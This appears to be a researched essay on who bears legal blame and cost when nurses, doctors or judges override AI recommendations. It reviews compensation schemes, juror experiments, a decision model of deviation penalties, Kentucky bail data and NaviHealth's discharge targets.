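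New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme covers injuries caused by a failure to give treatment in time, so a patient could be eligible even if the nurse did everything right. The patient would have to show that the delay caused the injury, since the scheme does not cover harm that comes wholly or substantially from the underlying illness. Until Parliament removed the requirement in 2005, some claims depended on a finding of medical error, which gave clinicians a reason to resist them. The nurse can still face a complaint to the Health and Disability Commissioner, which can lead to a disciplinary case.

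Denmark's scheme uses one standard for payment and another for blame. It compensates patients if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury by acting differently. If a sepsis specialist would have recognised what an ordinary careful nurse missed, the patient could be paid without anyone finding the nurse at fault.

No-fault schemes provide weak deterrence. If a national fund pays compensation and a hospital's contribution does not depend on its record, the hospital saves nothing by fixing its alarms. A levy on each tool that rises with the injuries associated with it could restore some of the incentive to prevent them. The American fund for vaccine injuries already raises its money from a tax on each dose, though at a flat rate.

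| Who bears the loss | Is the patient paid? | Is the nurse sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Yes, if the nurse was careless or the hospital itself was at fault | Discipline and licensing action remain possible |
| The manufacturer | Only if a defect in the tool contributed to the harm | Not by the claim, though the developer may seek a contribution |
| A liability insurer | Only if the policyholder is liable | Insurance does not prevent it |
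| A no-fault fund | Yes, if the scheme covers the delay | Not by the fund, but regulators can still act |

None of the four settles what happens to the nurse, so protecting the nurse as well as compensating the patient requires a separate rule against retaliation.

Employer liability extends easily to engineering, where the company that runs an electricity network would usually have to pay if an engineer carelessly overruled a fault warning and someone was hurt. It is poorly suited to American courts, because judges have immunity and governments seldom owe anything to people harmed by someone a judge released. Those victims can apply to state compensation funds, which pay limited sums regardless of fault.

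### When the tool was right

Developers have a good answer to much of this argument. A company whose tool correctly warned a hospital about a dying patient has done what the hospital paid for. Making the company pay whenever someone ignored a correct warning could also backfire, because its surest way to avoid paying would be to make its warnings impossible to dismiss. Patients would then lose the benefit of correct overrides.

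At Three Mile Island, the automatic system was right, but the people who designed the control room had made it look wrong. It is fair to hold developers responsible for displays and false alarms that lead careful people to reject good advice. If a nurse mistakenly overrides a system whose display is clear and whose alarms are mostly true, responsibility lies with the hospital for its training and staffing, with the nurse, or with nobody.

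Organisational liability can also push hospitals to defer to AI. If a nurse follows a mistaken recommendation, the hospital may be able to recover some of the damages from the developer, but it will usually pay alone if a nurse mistakenly overrides a correct one. A hospital that looked only at its own costs would therefore prefer its nurses to follow the software when in doubt. The difference shrinks if the hospital can recover little from the developer. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability already distance AI companies from the harm their products cause. She would move liability away from the people who use AI and towards those who make the decisions behind it.

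### Whether anyone would answer

Spreading responsibility may also mean that nobody is held responsible. Adensamer and colleagues list the people who might share it: the executives who approve a system, the staff who fit it into daily work, the developers, testers and auditors, and the user. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a group is responsible for a result but nobody can say which member is. For example, a hospital can blame the developer's software, the developer can blame the hospital's settings, and both can blame the nurse.

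In April 2026, members of a committee of the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists in California, also worried that AB 2575's anti-retaliation rule might free workers from professional accountability and put all of it on the employer. Ortega then added the clause that kept the standard of care.

Ordinary people do not seem to blame one party less because another is also to blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who put a high level of blame on both the developers and the users of AI systems whose decisions caused harm. But the participants judged decisions made by an AI, not overrides, and public blame does not oblige a company to pay or explain.

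An organisation can reduce the problem by assigning responsibilities before it switches a tool on. Adensamer and colleagues worked with Vienna's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to build VerA, an online tool that helps employers and works councils assign these responsibilities and points out gaps and conflicts of interest. For the sepsis software, a hospital could make one manager responsible for the alarm threshold and another for training. If staff then overlooked a true alarm among many false ones, the first manager would have to account for it.

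The law could also let the family claim the full amount from the hospital and leave the hospital to recover the developer's share, so that the family doesn't pay for a dispute between the two. It can make the organisation responsible for explaining what happened as well. In England, a legal duty of candour requires health care providers to tell patients when a serious safety incident has harmed them, give a truthful account and apologise. The family can therefore learn that a nurse dismissed a true alarm, and why it looked false, even if nobody punishes the nurse.

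## Whether a wrong override is blamed more than wrong reliance

If a patient is harmed after a nurse dismisses a true alarm, the family may sue, and in the United States a jury may then have to decide whether the nurse met the standard of care. Jurors may judge that nurse more harshly than one who trusted a wrong low-risk rating, even if the patient suffered the same harm. In the main experiments, which concern doctors rather than nurses, participants usually blamed a doctor who had wrongly rejected the AI's recommendation more than one who had wrongly followed it. But the size of the difference varies a great deal, and part of the best-known result is unrelated to the override.

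### The chemotherapy experiment

Courts look to what other doctors do, so Nicholson Price and colleagues warned in 2019 that following unusual advice from an AI would increase a doctor's risk of liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction on American adults in March 2020, using a case that Price's team had invented.

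In the case, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harms the patient. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

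| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Dose the patient received | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed the AI | Standard | 5.77 |
| Nonstandard dose | Followed the AI | Nonstandard | 5.09 |
| Nonstandard dose | Overrode the AI | Standard | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Overrode the AI | Nonstandard | 3.87 |

Both versions with mistaken reliance got higher ratings than either version with a mistaken override. Still, only one of the four ratings fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards excusing the doctor in the other three versions.

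Tobia and colleagues also asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. That matters because some American courts define the standard of care by what doctors customarily do, and others by what a reasonable doctor would do.

One weakness of the experiment is that excluding participants may have made its groups less comparable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four versions, then excluded 693 of the 2,060 who finished because they had failed questions checking that they understood the case. Random assignment should have produced groups of similar size, but 761 of the remaining participants had read about a doctor who followed the AI and only 595 about one who overrode it. The override versions were apparently harder to follow, and people who understood them may have differed from those who did not. Tobia and colleagues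 report that the results hold when they include everyone.

### Separating the override from the dose

The most striking difference in the table is the 1.90 points between the top and bottom rows. In both, the AI recommended the standard dose. But the doctor in the bottom row both rejected the AI's recommendation and gave a patient five times the usual amount of a toxic drug, and participants might have disliked either action.

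To find the effect of the override alone, one can compare doctors who gave the same dose:

- Among doctors who gave the standard dose, those who followed the AI scored 5.77 and those who overrode it 4.55, a difference of 1.22.
- Among doctors who gave the nonstandard dose, those who followed the AI scored 5.09 and those who overrode it 3.87, again a difference of 1.22.

Giving the nonstandard dose lowered the rating by 0.68 points, both for doctors who followed the AI (5.77 − 5.09) and for those who overrode it (4.55 − 3.87). The 1.90-point difference is the sum of this effect and the effect of overriding the AI, so about a third of it reflects the dose.

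When the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the doctor loses 1.22 points with participants for overriding it but regains 0.68 for returning to the standard dose, a net loss of 0.54. Tobia and colleagues conclude that doctors do not necessarily make themselves safer by rejecting unusual advice.

A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert is usually in a worse position than one who calls a doctor to a patient with a low risk score. The alert typically recommends the hospital's standard protocol, so dismissing it departs from both the software and normal practice. Calling the doctor departs only from the software, because an extra examination is not unorthodox.

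*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. The researchers wanted to know whether the result would hold in a country without malpractice juries. German judges decide these cases but rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers asked the doctors to imagine themselves as such experts. After exclusions, the samples contained 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German university hospitals.

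The same subtraction works for each sample. Every figure below is the rating for following the AI minus the rating for overriding it.

| Sample | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the nonstandard dose | Average penalty for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22 | 5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22 | 1.22 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 − 5.03 = 0.42 | 5.16 − 4.74 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
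| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 − 4.94 = 0.30 | 4.80 − 4.73 = 0.07 | 0.19 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 − 5.79 = 0.24 | 6.07 − 5.31 = 0.76 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures show what the number should be.)

Participants in all four samples penalised the override, though the German adults did so only slightly. Among German doctors, the penalty appears three times as large when the patient received the nonstandard dose, but the sample of doctors is so small that this difference could be due to chance. Even the doctors' average penalty of 0.50 is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

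The German doctors were also more lenient overall. They gave 5.31 to the doctor who rejected standard advice and prescribed the nonstandard dose, almost as high as the best rating from American adults in 2023. A panel of peers might therefore treat a mistaken override more gently than a jury would. But these doctors still seem to have counted the AI's contrary advice against their colleague, which is a problem for the substitution test because it relies on peers.

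### Why the American penalty may have shrunk

Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a sign that the earlier pattern has lasted, and the four versions did come out in the same order. But the penalty for overriding fell by about two-thirds, from 0.7 of a standard deviation to about a quarter of one. On the published figures, the fall of 0.80 points is about six times its standard error, far too large to be explained by chance differences in who took part.

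Most of the change came from greater leniency towards doctors who overrode the AI. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.9, while the average for doctors who followed it fell from 5.4 to 5.3. Tobia and colleagues had instead predicted that as AI became more common, people would come to see following it as normal, and the legal incentive to accept its advice would grow.

One possible explanation is that people had learned more about AI's mistakes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the two surveys, and by the end of 2023 many Americans had seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. That experience may make it easier to imagine why a sensible doctor would reject an AI's advice.

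Experience with chatbots cannot fully explain the change, because the penalty for giving the nonstandard dose also fell, from 0.68 to 0.29, and such experience gives people no reason to mind an unusual dose less. Both penalties would have shrunk if participants in 2023 had read less attentively or been more reluctant to criticise any doctor. The 2023 researchers also recruited through a different platform and balanced the sample on more characteristics, including education and income. They excluded nearly half of the Americans who took part, compared with about a third in 2020. Neither paper tests these explanations against one another.

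For anyone estimating how American jurors would react today, 0.4 is a better starting point than 1.2, although it too is three years old.

### Missed findings on scans

Neither chemotherapy experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so neither can show whether a doctor who overrides a tool ends up worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. This difference is the deviation penalty, which is how much worse off a person is after making an error against a recommendation than after making the same error without one.

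In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues measured whether people blame a wrong override more than wrong reliance. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. Both radiologists were being sued. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

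| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

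The deviation penalty was about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed (72.9 − 56.3) and 14 for the cancer (78.7 − 65.2). When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, blame was only slightly lower than with no AI, and the difference could be chance. So the gap between mistaken overrides and mistaken agreement came mainly from extra blame for the override.

Telling participants the AI's error rate changed some of these judgements. When they learned that half of the AI's positive results were wrong, the share siding with the brain-bleed patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, not significantly different from the share when no AI was involved. In *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein told Brown University that people may think "AI is magic", and may sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes.

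Radiologists who use such software are more skeptical of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who had an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds, found that only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Only two trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression.

Disclosure does not fully solve the problem, however. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding with the patient by less than six points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggested that the severity of the outcomes or the nature of the two conditions might explain why the cases differed. Disclosure also helped radiologists who had agreed with a wrong AI, because participants heard that its all-clears were almost always correct. With error rates disclosed,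 participants still blamed overriding the AI more than agreeing with it, by 15 points for the brain bleed and 17 for the cancer.

The defence would have more evidence to use in some real cases. For example, a nurse sued for overriding an alert from Epic's first sepsis model could point out how often the model's alerts were false, if the court allowed it.

### Whether the extra blame is unfair

A deviation penalty does not prove that jurors are biased, because a warning gives a careful person a reason to look again. Suppose a radiologist would normally expect one in twenty scans from a group of patients to show a bleed. If half of the software's flags are correct, a flag raises the chance to one in two. A quick look that would have been adequate without the flag may then be careless.

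Hindsight could produce the same result for a worse reason. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of reading errors, quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. In an ordinary trial, an expert points out the abnormality years later, but with AI, the software had already flagged it before the radiologist finished the report. A juror may forget that the software also flagged many healthy scans.

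If jurors are asking whether the radiologist took the warning seriously, evidence of extra care should reduce the blame. Bernstein's team tested a similar idea in 2026 and reported the results in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. They told 282 people about a patient with stroke symptoms who needed a brain scan before receiving t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots but can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

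In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI's result and then with it, and reached the same conclusion both times. About 75% of the people given the single-reading version (106 of 142) thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the two-reading version (74 of 140). The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33.

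Participants in both groups knew that the AI had been right and that the patient had suffered terrible harm. Only the procedure differed, so ordinary people can evidently give some weight to how a decision was made even when they know the outcome. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the 53% is close to what the researchers had found when the radiologist used no AI. Reading twice may therefore remove the deviation penalty, although the two figures come from groups recruited for different studies.

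Why the second reading helped is less clear. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors reward deliberate professional judgement, whereas a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not fit the case, because the radiologist who read the scan once had overruled the AI.

The radiologist in the second version both formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result and looked at the scan twice, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. The difference is important to hospitals because noting a first impression takes seconds, while a full second reading takes much longer. It also matters for nurses, who can examine a patient again after an alarm but often have no earlier opinion to record, because the alarm is what brought them to the bedside. No one has tested whether two readings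 would protect a radiologist from blame when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

### From ratings to verdicts

All these experiments begin with a harmed patient. A doctor deciding whether to override does not know that harm will follow, and the legal risk depends on two things:

chance of being held liable = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs

The experiments measure only how jurors judge a doctor once harm has occurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that following a doubtful recommendation carries a 20% chance of harm, and that a jury would then find against the doctor 40% of the time. The doctor's overall risk of being found liable is 8%. If overriding cuts the chance of harm to 10%, the overall risk is 6% even if the jury would find against the doctor 60% of the time. Tobia and colleagues also argue, without figures, that a doctor with strong grounds for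 thinking the AI wrong can be legally safer overriding it, despite jurors' preference for following the AI.

Real jurors would also hear experts on both sides, deliberate and reach a joint verdict. Mean ratings do not translate directly into verdicts, so the fall from 5.45 to 5.03 among American adults in 2023 might change the result of many trials or hardly any, depending on how many jurors were close to deciding the other way. The radiology studies are closer to a jury's task because participants answered yes or no, but each still decided alone after reading a short text.

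Most claims never reach a courtroom, but experiments can still matter to those that settle, because lawyers negotiate based on what they think a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 radiology study, told Penn State that such findings could help a hospital decide whether to settle (*How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

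The experiments with American adults are a poor guide to English claims, even those that reach trial, because a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, received 15,236 new clinical claims in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Legal Futures' *NHS bill for legal costs flatlines* reports that a record 84% of clinical negligence claims ended without court proceedings. The German doctors judged the case as experts would, so they are probably the closest match to the people whose opinions decide English claims.

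### What real claims show so far

Actual claims provide little evidence yet about overrides. In guidance updated in September 2026, NHS Resolution states that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. It expects patients to sue the AI's developer far less often than the NHS organisation that treated them.

The guidance lists what lawyers may argue about: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to use their own judgement, whether staff used the tool as its approval and their training required, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. These points mainly concern mistaken reliance or misuse, and the list does not mention a clinician who rejected advice that proved correct. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, raised a similar concern in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026), warning that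 clinicians who use AI risk absorbing all the legal responsibility if a patient comes to harm.

American court records provide similar evidence. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha published a search of court decisions that found 51 cases of physical injury involving software, much of it older than modern AI. The medical cases involved either flawed systems for managing care, doctors who had relied on faulty recommendations, or devices that malfunctioned.

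This need not contradict the experiments. Jurors may blame each mistaken override more heavily while mistaken reliance still produces more lawsuits, because people follow AI more often than they reject it. Mistaken overrides are also harder to find in the records. If a doctor ignores a correct warning, the patient's lawyer can sue over a missed diagnosis, and the claim may never be labelled as AI-related. Someone asked NHS Resolution, in a freedom-of-information request, how many claims had technology, software or AI as a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed the request as *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)*, which suggests that its claims database had no category for AI. A dismissed sepsis alarm would fit none of those three causes.

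Claims also take time to appear. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over each imaging technology came more than ten years after its introduction for ultrasound, eight years for CT scanning and four years for MRI. If that trend continues, lawsuits over AI should come sooner, but NHS Resolution warns that some claims take many years to reach it.

### Outside medicine

The same penalty may not apply in other work, since the most relevant experiments on judges found none. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three American samples. They expected people to blame a judge less for agreeing with an algorithm and more for disagreeing with it, but the results supported neither prediction. The algorithm's advice also made no more difference than advice from other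 sources.

None of the medical studies included a doctor who rejected correct advice from a human colleague, so the penalty they found may be for ignoring any good warning, not specifically for ignoring a machine. Blame may also depend on what people expect of the job. They expect judges to exercise discretion, but they may think of reading a scan as a task with a right answer.

Experiments on cars come closer to an engineer's position, because a person and a machine share control of a physical system. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described cars in which either driver, human or machine, could take over from the other. When a human overrode a machine that was driving correctly and killed a pedestrian, participants put more of the blame on the human, who had made the only mistake. When the human wrongly relied on a machine that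 was heading for the pedestrian, both were at fault, but participants played down the machine's share of the blame.

For engineers and architects, the discussion is still mostly about reliance. Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports legal experts' view that architects' growing use of AI is complicating liability and changing how their insurers assess risk. An architect who rejects a correct warning from design software could also face a claim, and the client's lawyer would probably have a record of the warning.

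## Whether fear of blame changes what operators decide

American jurors seem to blame a doctor more for wrongly rejecting an AI's advice than for wrongly following it, but this affects patients only if doctors expect the blame and change their decisions because of it. A nurse who knows nothing about jurors may still fear a manager, and another may know the risk of blame and override anyway. An economic model shows how such fear would change decisions. Evidence that it does comes mainly from a study of Kentucky judges and from workplaces where managers watched how closely staff followed a score.

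### How a deviation penalty moves the decision

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is safe and release is risky. For a nurse who hears a sepsis alarm, the safe action is to start treatment, as the alarm recommends, and the risky one is to dismiss the alarm.

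Either choice can be a mistake. Let C be the cost of treating a patient who turns out to be well, and H the cost of dismissing the alarm when the patient has sepsis. Let p be the chance of sepsis given everything the nurse knows, including the fact that the alarm sounded. Dismissing the alarm then costs p × H on average, and treating costs (1 − p) × C. Dismissal is the better choice when

p ≤ C ÷ (C + H)

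If C is 1 and H is 4, the nurse should dismiss the alarm when the chance of sepsis is at most 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a deviation penalty, D, which applies only to a mistake made against the recommendation. A nurse who dismisses a true alarm now loses H + D, while the harm to the patient is still H. The nurse will therefore dismiss the alarm only when p ≤ C ÷ (C + H + D). A penalty of 5 halves the threshold to 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

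A penalty can also apply when the software recommends the risky action and the person wrongly chooses the safe one. The threshold then rises to (C + D) ÷ (C + H + D). McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in practice, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit and nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

| What the software recommends | Deviation penalty | Calculation | The person takes the risky action if the chance of a bad outcome is at most |
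|---|---|---|---|
| Either action | 0 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) | 20% |
| The safe action | 5 | 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) | 10% |
| The risky action | 1 | (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 4 + 1) | 33% |

Suppose the alarm alone implies a 37% chance of sepsis, but the nurse examines the patient, finds nothing wrong, and lowers the estimate to 13%. Dismissing the alarm now has an expected loss of 0.52 (13% of 4), against 0.87 (87% of 1) for treatment. The penalty raises the nurse's expected loss from dismissal to 1.17 (13% of 9), so the nurse treats the patient and doesn't act on the examination, which provided useful information that the software lacked.

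Fear of blame affects decisions most in uncertain cases. A nurse who is sure the patient is well doesn't expect an override to be a mistake, so even a huge penalty for mistaken overrides won't change the nurse's decision. As the penalty grows, people override only when they are nearly certain.

### When a recommendation is worse than none

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a large enough penalty can make a recommendation worse than no recommendation. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The software sounds an alarm for 70% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of those without it. A nurse's examination is right for 80% of each group, and its errors are unrelated to the software's. The costs are still 1 and 4, and there is no penalty for unnecessary caution.

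| Arrangement | Missed cases of sepsis | Needless treatments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| Software, no deviation penalty | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| Software, deviation penalty of 5 | 12 | 352 | 400 |
| Software that sounds only strong alarms, deviation penalty of 5 | 28 | 176 | 288 |

Without a penalty, the nurse treats everyone who looks ill and dismisses alarms for patients who look well, so this software makes no difference. The penalty leads the nurse to also treat patients who look well whenever the alarm sounds. This catches 28 more cases of sepsis but adds 192 needless treatments and raises the total cost by a quarter.

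McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software withhold its recommendation when its prediction is least certain. In the example, the software sounds 380 alarms, of which 140 are true. Suppose it can identify 80 strong alarms, 60 of them true, and sounds only those. The nurse treats every patient with a strong alarm and relies on the examination for everyone else. This arrangement, shown in the table's last row, outperforms all the others. A sepsis algorithm that Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues published in 2021 already works somewhat like this, because it can return "I don't know".

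McLaughlin and Spiess also prove more generally that if a neutral answer carries no penalty, a designer can always find a rule that does at least as well as the person alone or the machine alone. When the software normally displays a risk score, the designer can hide scores in the middle of the range. This would withhold useful information from someone who didn't fear blame, but a person who does may decide better without it.

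A hospital might find it hard to defend withholding these alarms. In the example, 80 of the 300 silenced alarms were true, so the software would give no warning about a group of patients with a 27% chance of sepsis. The family of a patient who died could reasonably ask why. If the hospital's records kept the hidden score, the family's lawyer might find it, and nurses who knew this would have to guess what the score was. Withholding advice would also leave the penalty for dismissing a strong alarm unchanged.

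Whether the penalty makes decisions worse depends on whether the nurse and the hospital agree on how serious each error is. If a missed case should count as a loss of 10 and nurses treat it as 4, the penalty partly corrects their mistake. The total loss would then be 472, compared with 560 when nurses trust their own judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that extra deference can improve decisions in such cases. A hospital that thinks its staff are too relaxed about sepsis therefore has a coherent reason to make them nervous about dismissing alarms, although training would be a more direct way to change their minds.

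### Fear of punishment or fear of regret

McLaughlin and Spiess assume the penalty in their model rather than measuring it. They suggest that it comes partly from institutions, since a bad result after an override may lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a manager will find a poor hire harder to explain if the software had rejected that candidate.

They also derive the same behaviour from psychology, with no employer or court involved. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and in 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated the ratio at about 2.25. If the nurse takes the recommendation as the starting point, a mistaken override feels like a loss. A harm of 4 would then feel like 9, which is the same as adding a deviation penalty of 5.

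Nurses may follow too many alarms because they fear being fired or because they expect to regret rejecting correct advice. A law against retaliation could reduce the fear but would do little about the regret. Since either could be the cause, following too many alarms is not by itself evidence that the hospital punishes anyone.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The strongest field evidence comes from *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Software usually delivers a prediction and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell which one changed people's decisions. Albright could separate their effects because Kentucky introduced the prediction before the recommendation.

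Court staff there scored each arrested person from 0 to 24, using 12 questions on topics such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

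On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail, which Albright calls "lenient bail", for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

After the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. The recommendation gave no new information to a judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk, so the increase suggests that recommendations influence decisions in other ways than by conveying information.

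Albright then looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

Part of that increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To estimate how often judges had already been considering it, Albright compared cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label differs but the recommendation is the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation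 itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points in marginal cases, an increase of 30–40%.

### Why less blame would explain the result

When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the law recommended the release, the judge can share the blame. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In the model's terms, the recommendation lowers H for a judge who follows it. If H falls from 4 to 2, the highest chance of misconduct at which the judge will release a defendant rises from 20% to 33%.

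This differs slightly from a deviation penalty. Kentucky's law recommended the risky action, so a judge who overrode it was being more cautious and seldom had to fear a visible mistake. The study therefore suggests that people do something more often when they expect less blame for it. It did not test whether judges become afraid to release a defendant when software recommends jail.

The result also suggests that recommendations don't always add to an operator's fear. Before the law, 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright's explanation implies that many judges had been strict to avoid blame, and that the recommendation protected them enough to be more lenient. A hospital tool that recommended leaving stable patients alone might similarly free doctors from ordering tests merely to protect themselves.

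Other explanations remain possible:

- **Obedience.** The recommendation came from the state legislature. Judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, or because the legislature persuaded them that jail was doing more harm than they had thought.
- **Effort.** Overriding required a reason and following did not. A few words are a small burden, but judges were making these decisions in minutes.
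- **Other parts of the law.** The statute ran to about 150 pages and changed policing as well as bail. Albright removed offences for which police now had to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, and used high-risk defendants as a comparison group. Something else in the law could still have affected only the lower-risk groups.
- **A short period of comparison.** Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of usable data from before the law.

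The least convincing alternative explanation is that the algorithm gave judges new information. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero, even though their low risk was already obvious. It is harder to rule out that judges were simply obeying the recommendations, because that would produce the same pattern as reduced blame. Albright describes the results as consistent with lower liability, but had no direct measure of what judges feared.

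Other evidence makes fear more plausible. Albright cites work by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That could reflect fear of criticism, though a shocking crime might also make judges overestimate the danger. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill people, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. An effect as large as Kentucky's has also appeared elsewhere. David Hausman found that American immigration officials released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's predictions changed at the same time.

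Tennis offers a cleaner test of whether people decide differently when a machine can expose their mistakes. David Almog and colleagues studied umpires at top tournaments before and after players could challenge calls using the Hawk-Eye camera system. Umpires made fewer mistakes once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, which suggests that the prospect of public correction made them more careful. They also called more balls in, which seems to have changed which mistakes they made. A wrong "out" call may be more embarrassing because it stops a rally that should have continued. However, umpires had no recommendation to override, because Hawk-Eye's result came only after the call.

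### NaviHealth's length-of-stay target

In the main model, operators are penalized for deviating from a recommendation only when the deviation is a mistake. But NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told case managers to keep rehabilitation stays close to an algorithm's projection, and counted extra days against that target even when the patient needed them.

McLaughlin and Spiess extend their model to this arrangement. The algorithm recommends the risky action, sending the patient home, and the safe action is a longer stay. Suppose an unneeded longer stay carries a loss of C, harm at home a loss of H, and every departure from the recommendation an additional flat loss of F. A case manager will then ask for more time only when the chance of harm at home exceeds (C + F) ÷ (C + H). If C is 1 and H is 4, that threshold is 20% when F is zero and 60% when F is 2. When F reaches 4, the case manager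 never asks, even if certain that the patient will come to harm.

Ross and Herman found that NaviHealth told case managers to stay within 3% of the projected days in 2022 and tightened this to 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, if the algorithm projects ten days per patient, one patient who needs five more days of intravenous antibiotics uses up the whole allowance for 50 patients. Patients who leave early can offset some of the extra days.

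Former employees described pressure from managers, who asked why a patient was not ready to leave on the projected date and questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought exceptions needed retraining. A training document gave case managers a reply to nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to discharge: "Why would this patient be any different?" One former case manager said the projection had been a way to anticipate a patient's stay, but under UnitedHealth staff had to meet it or face consequences.

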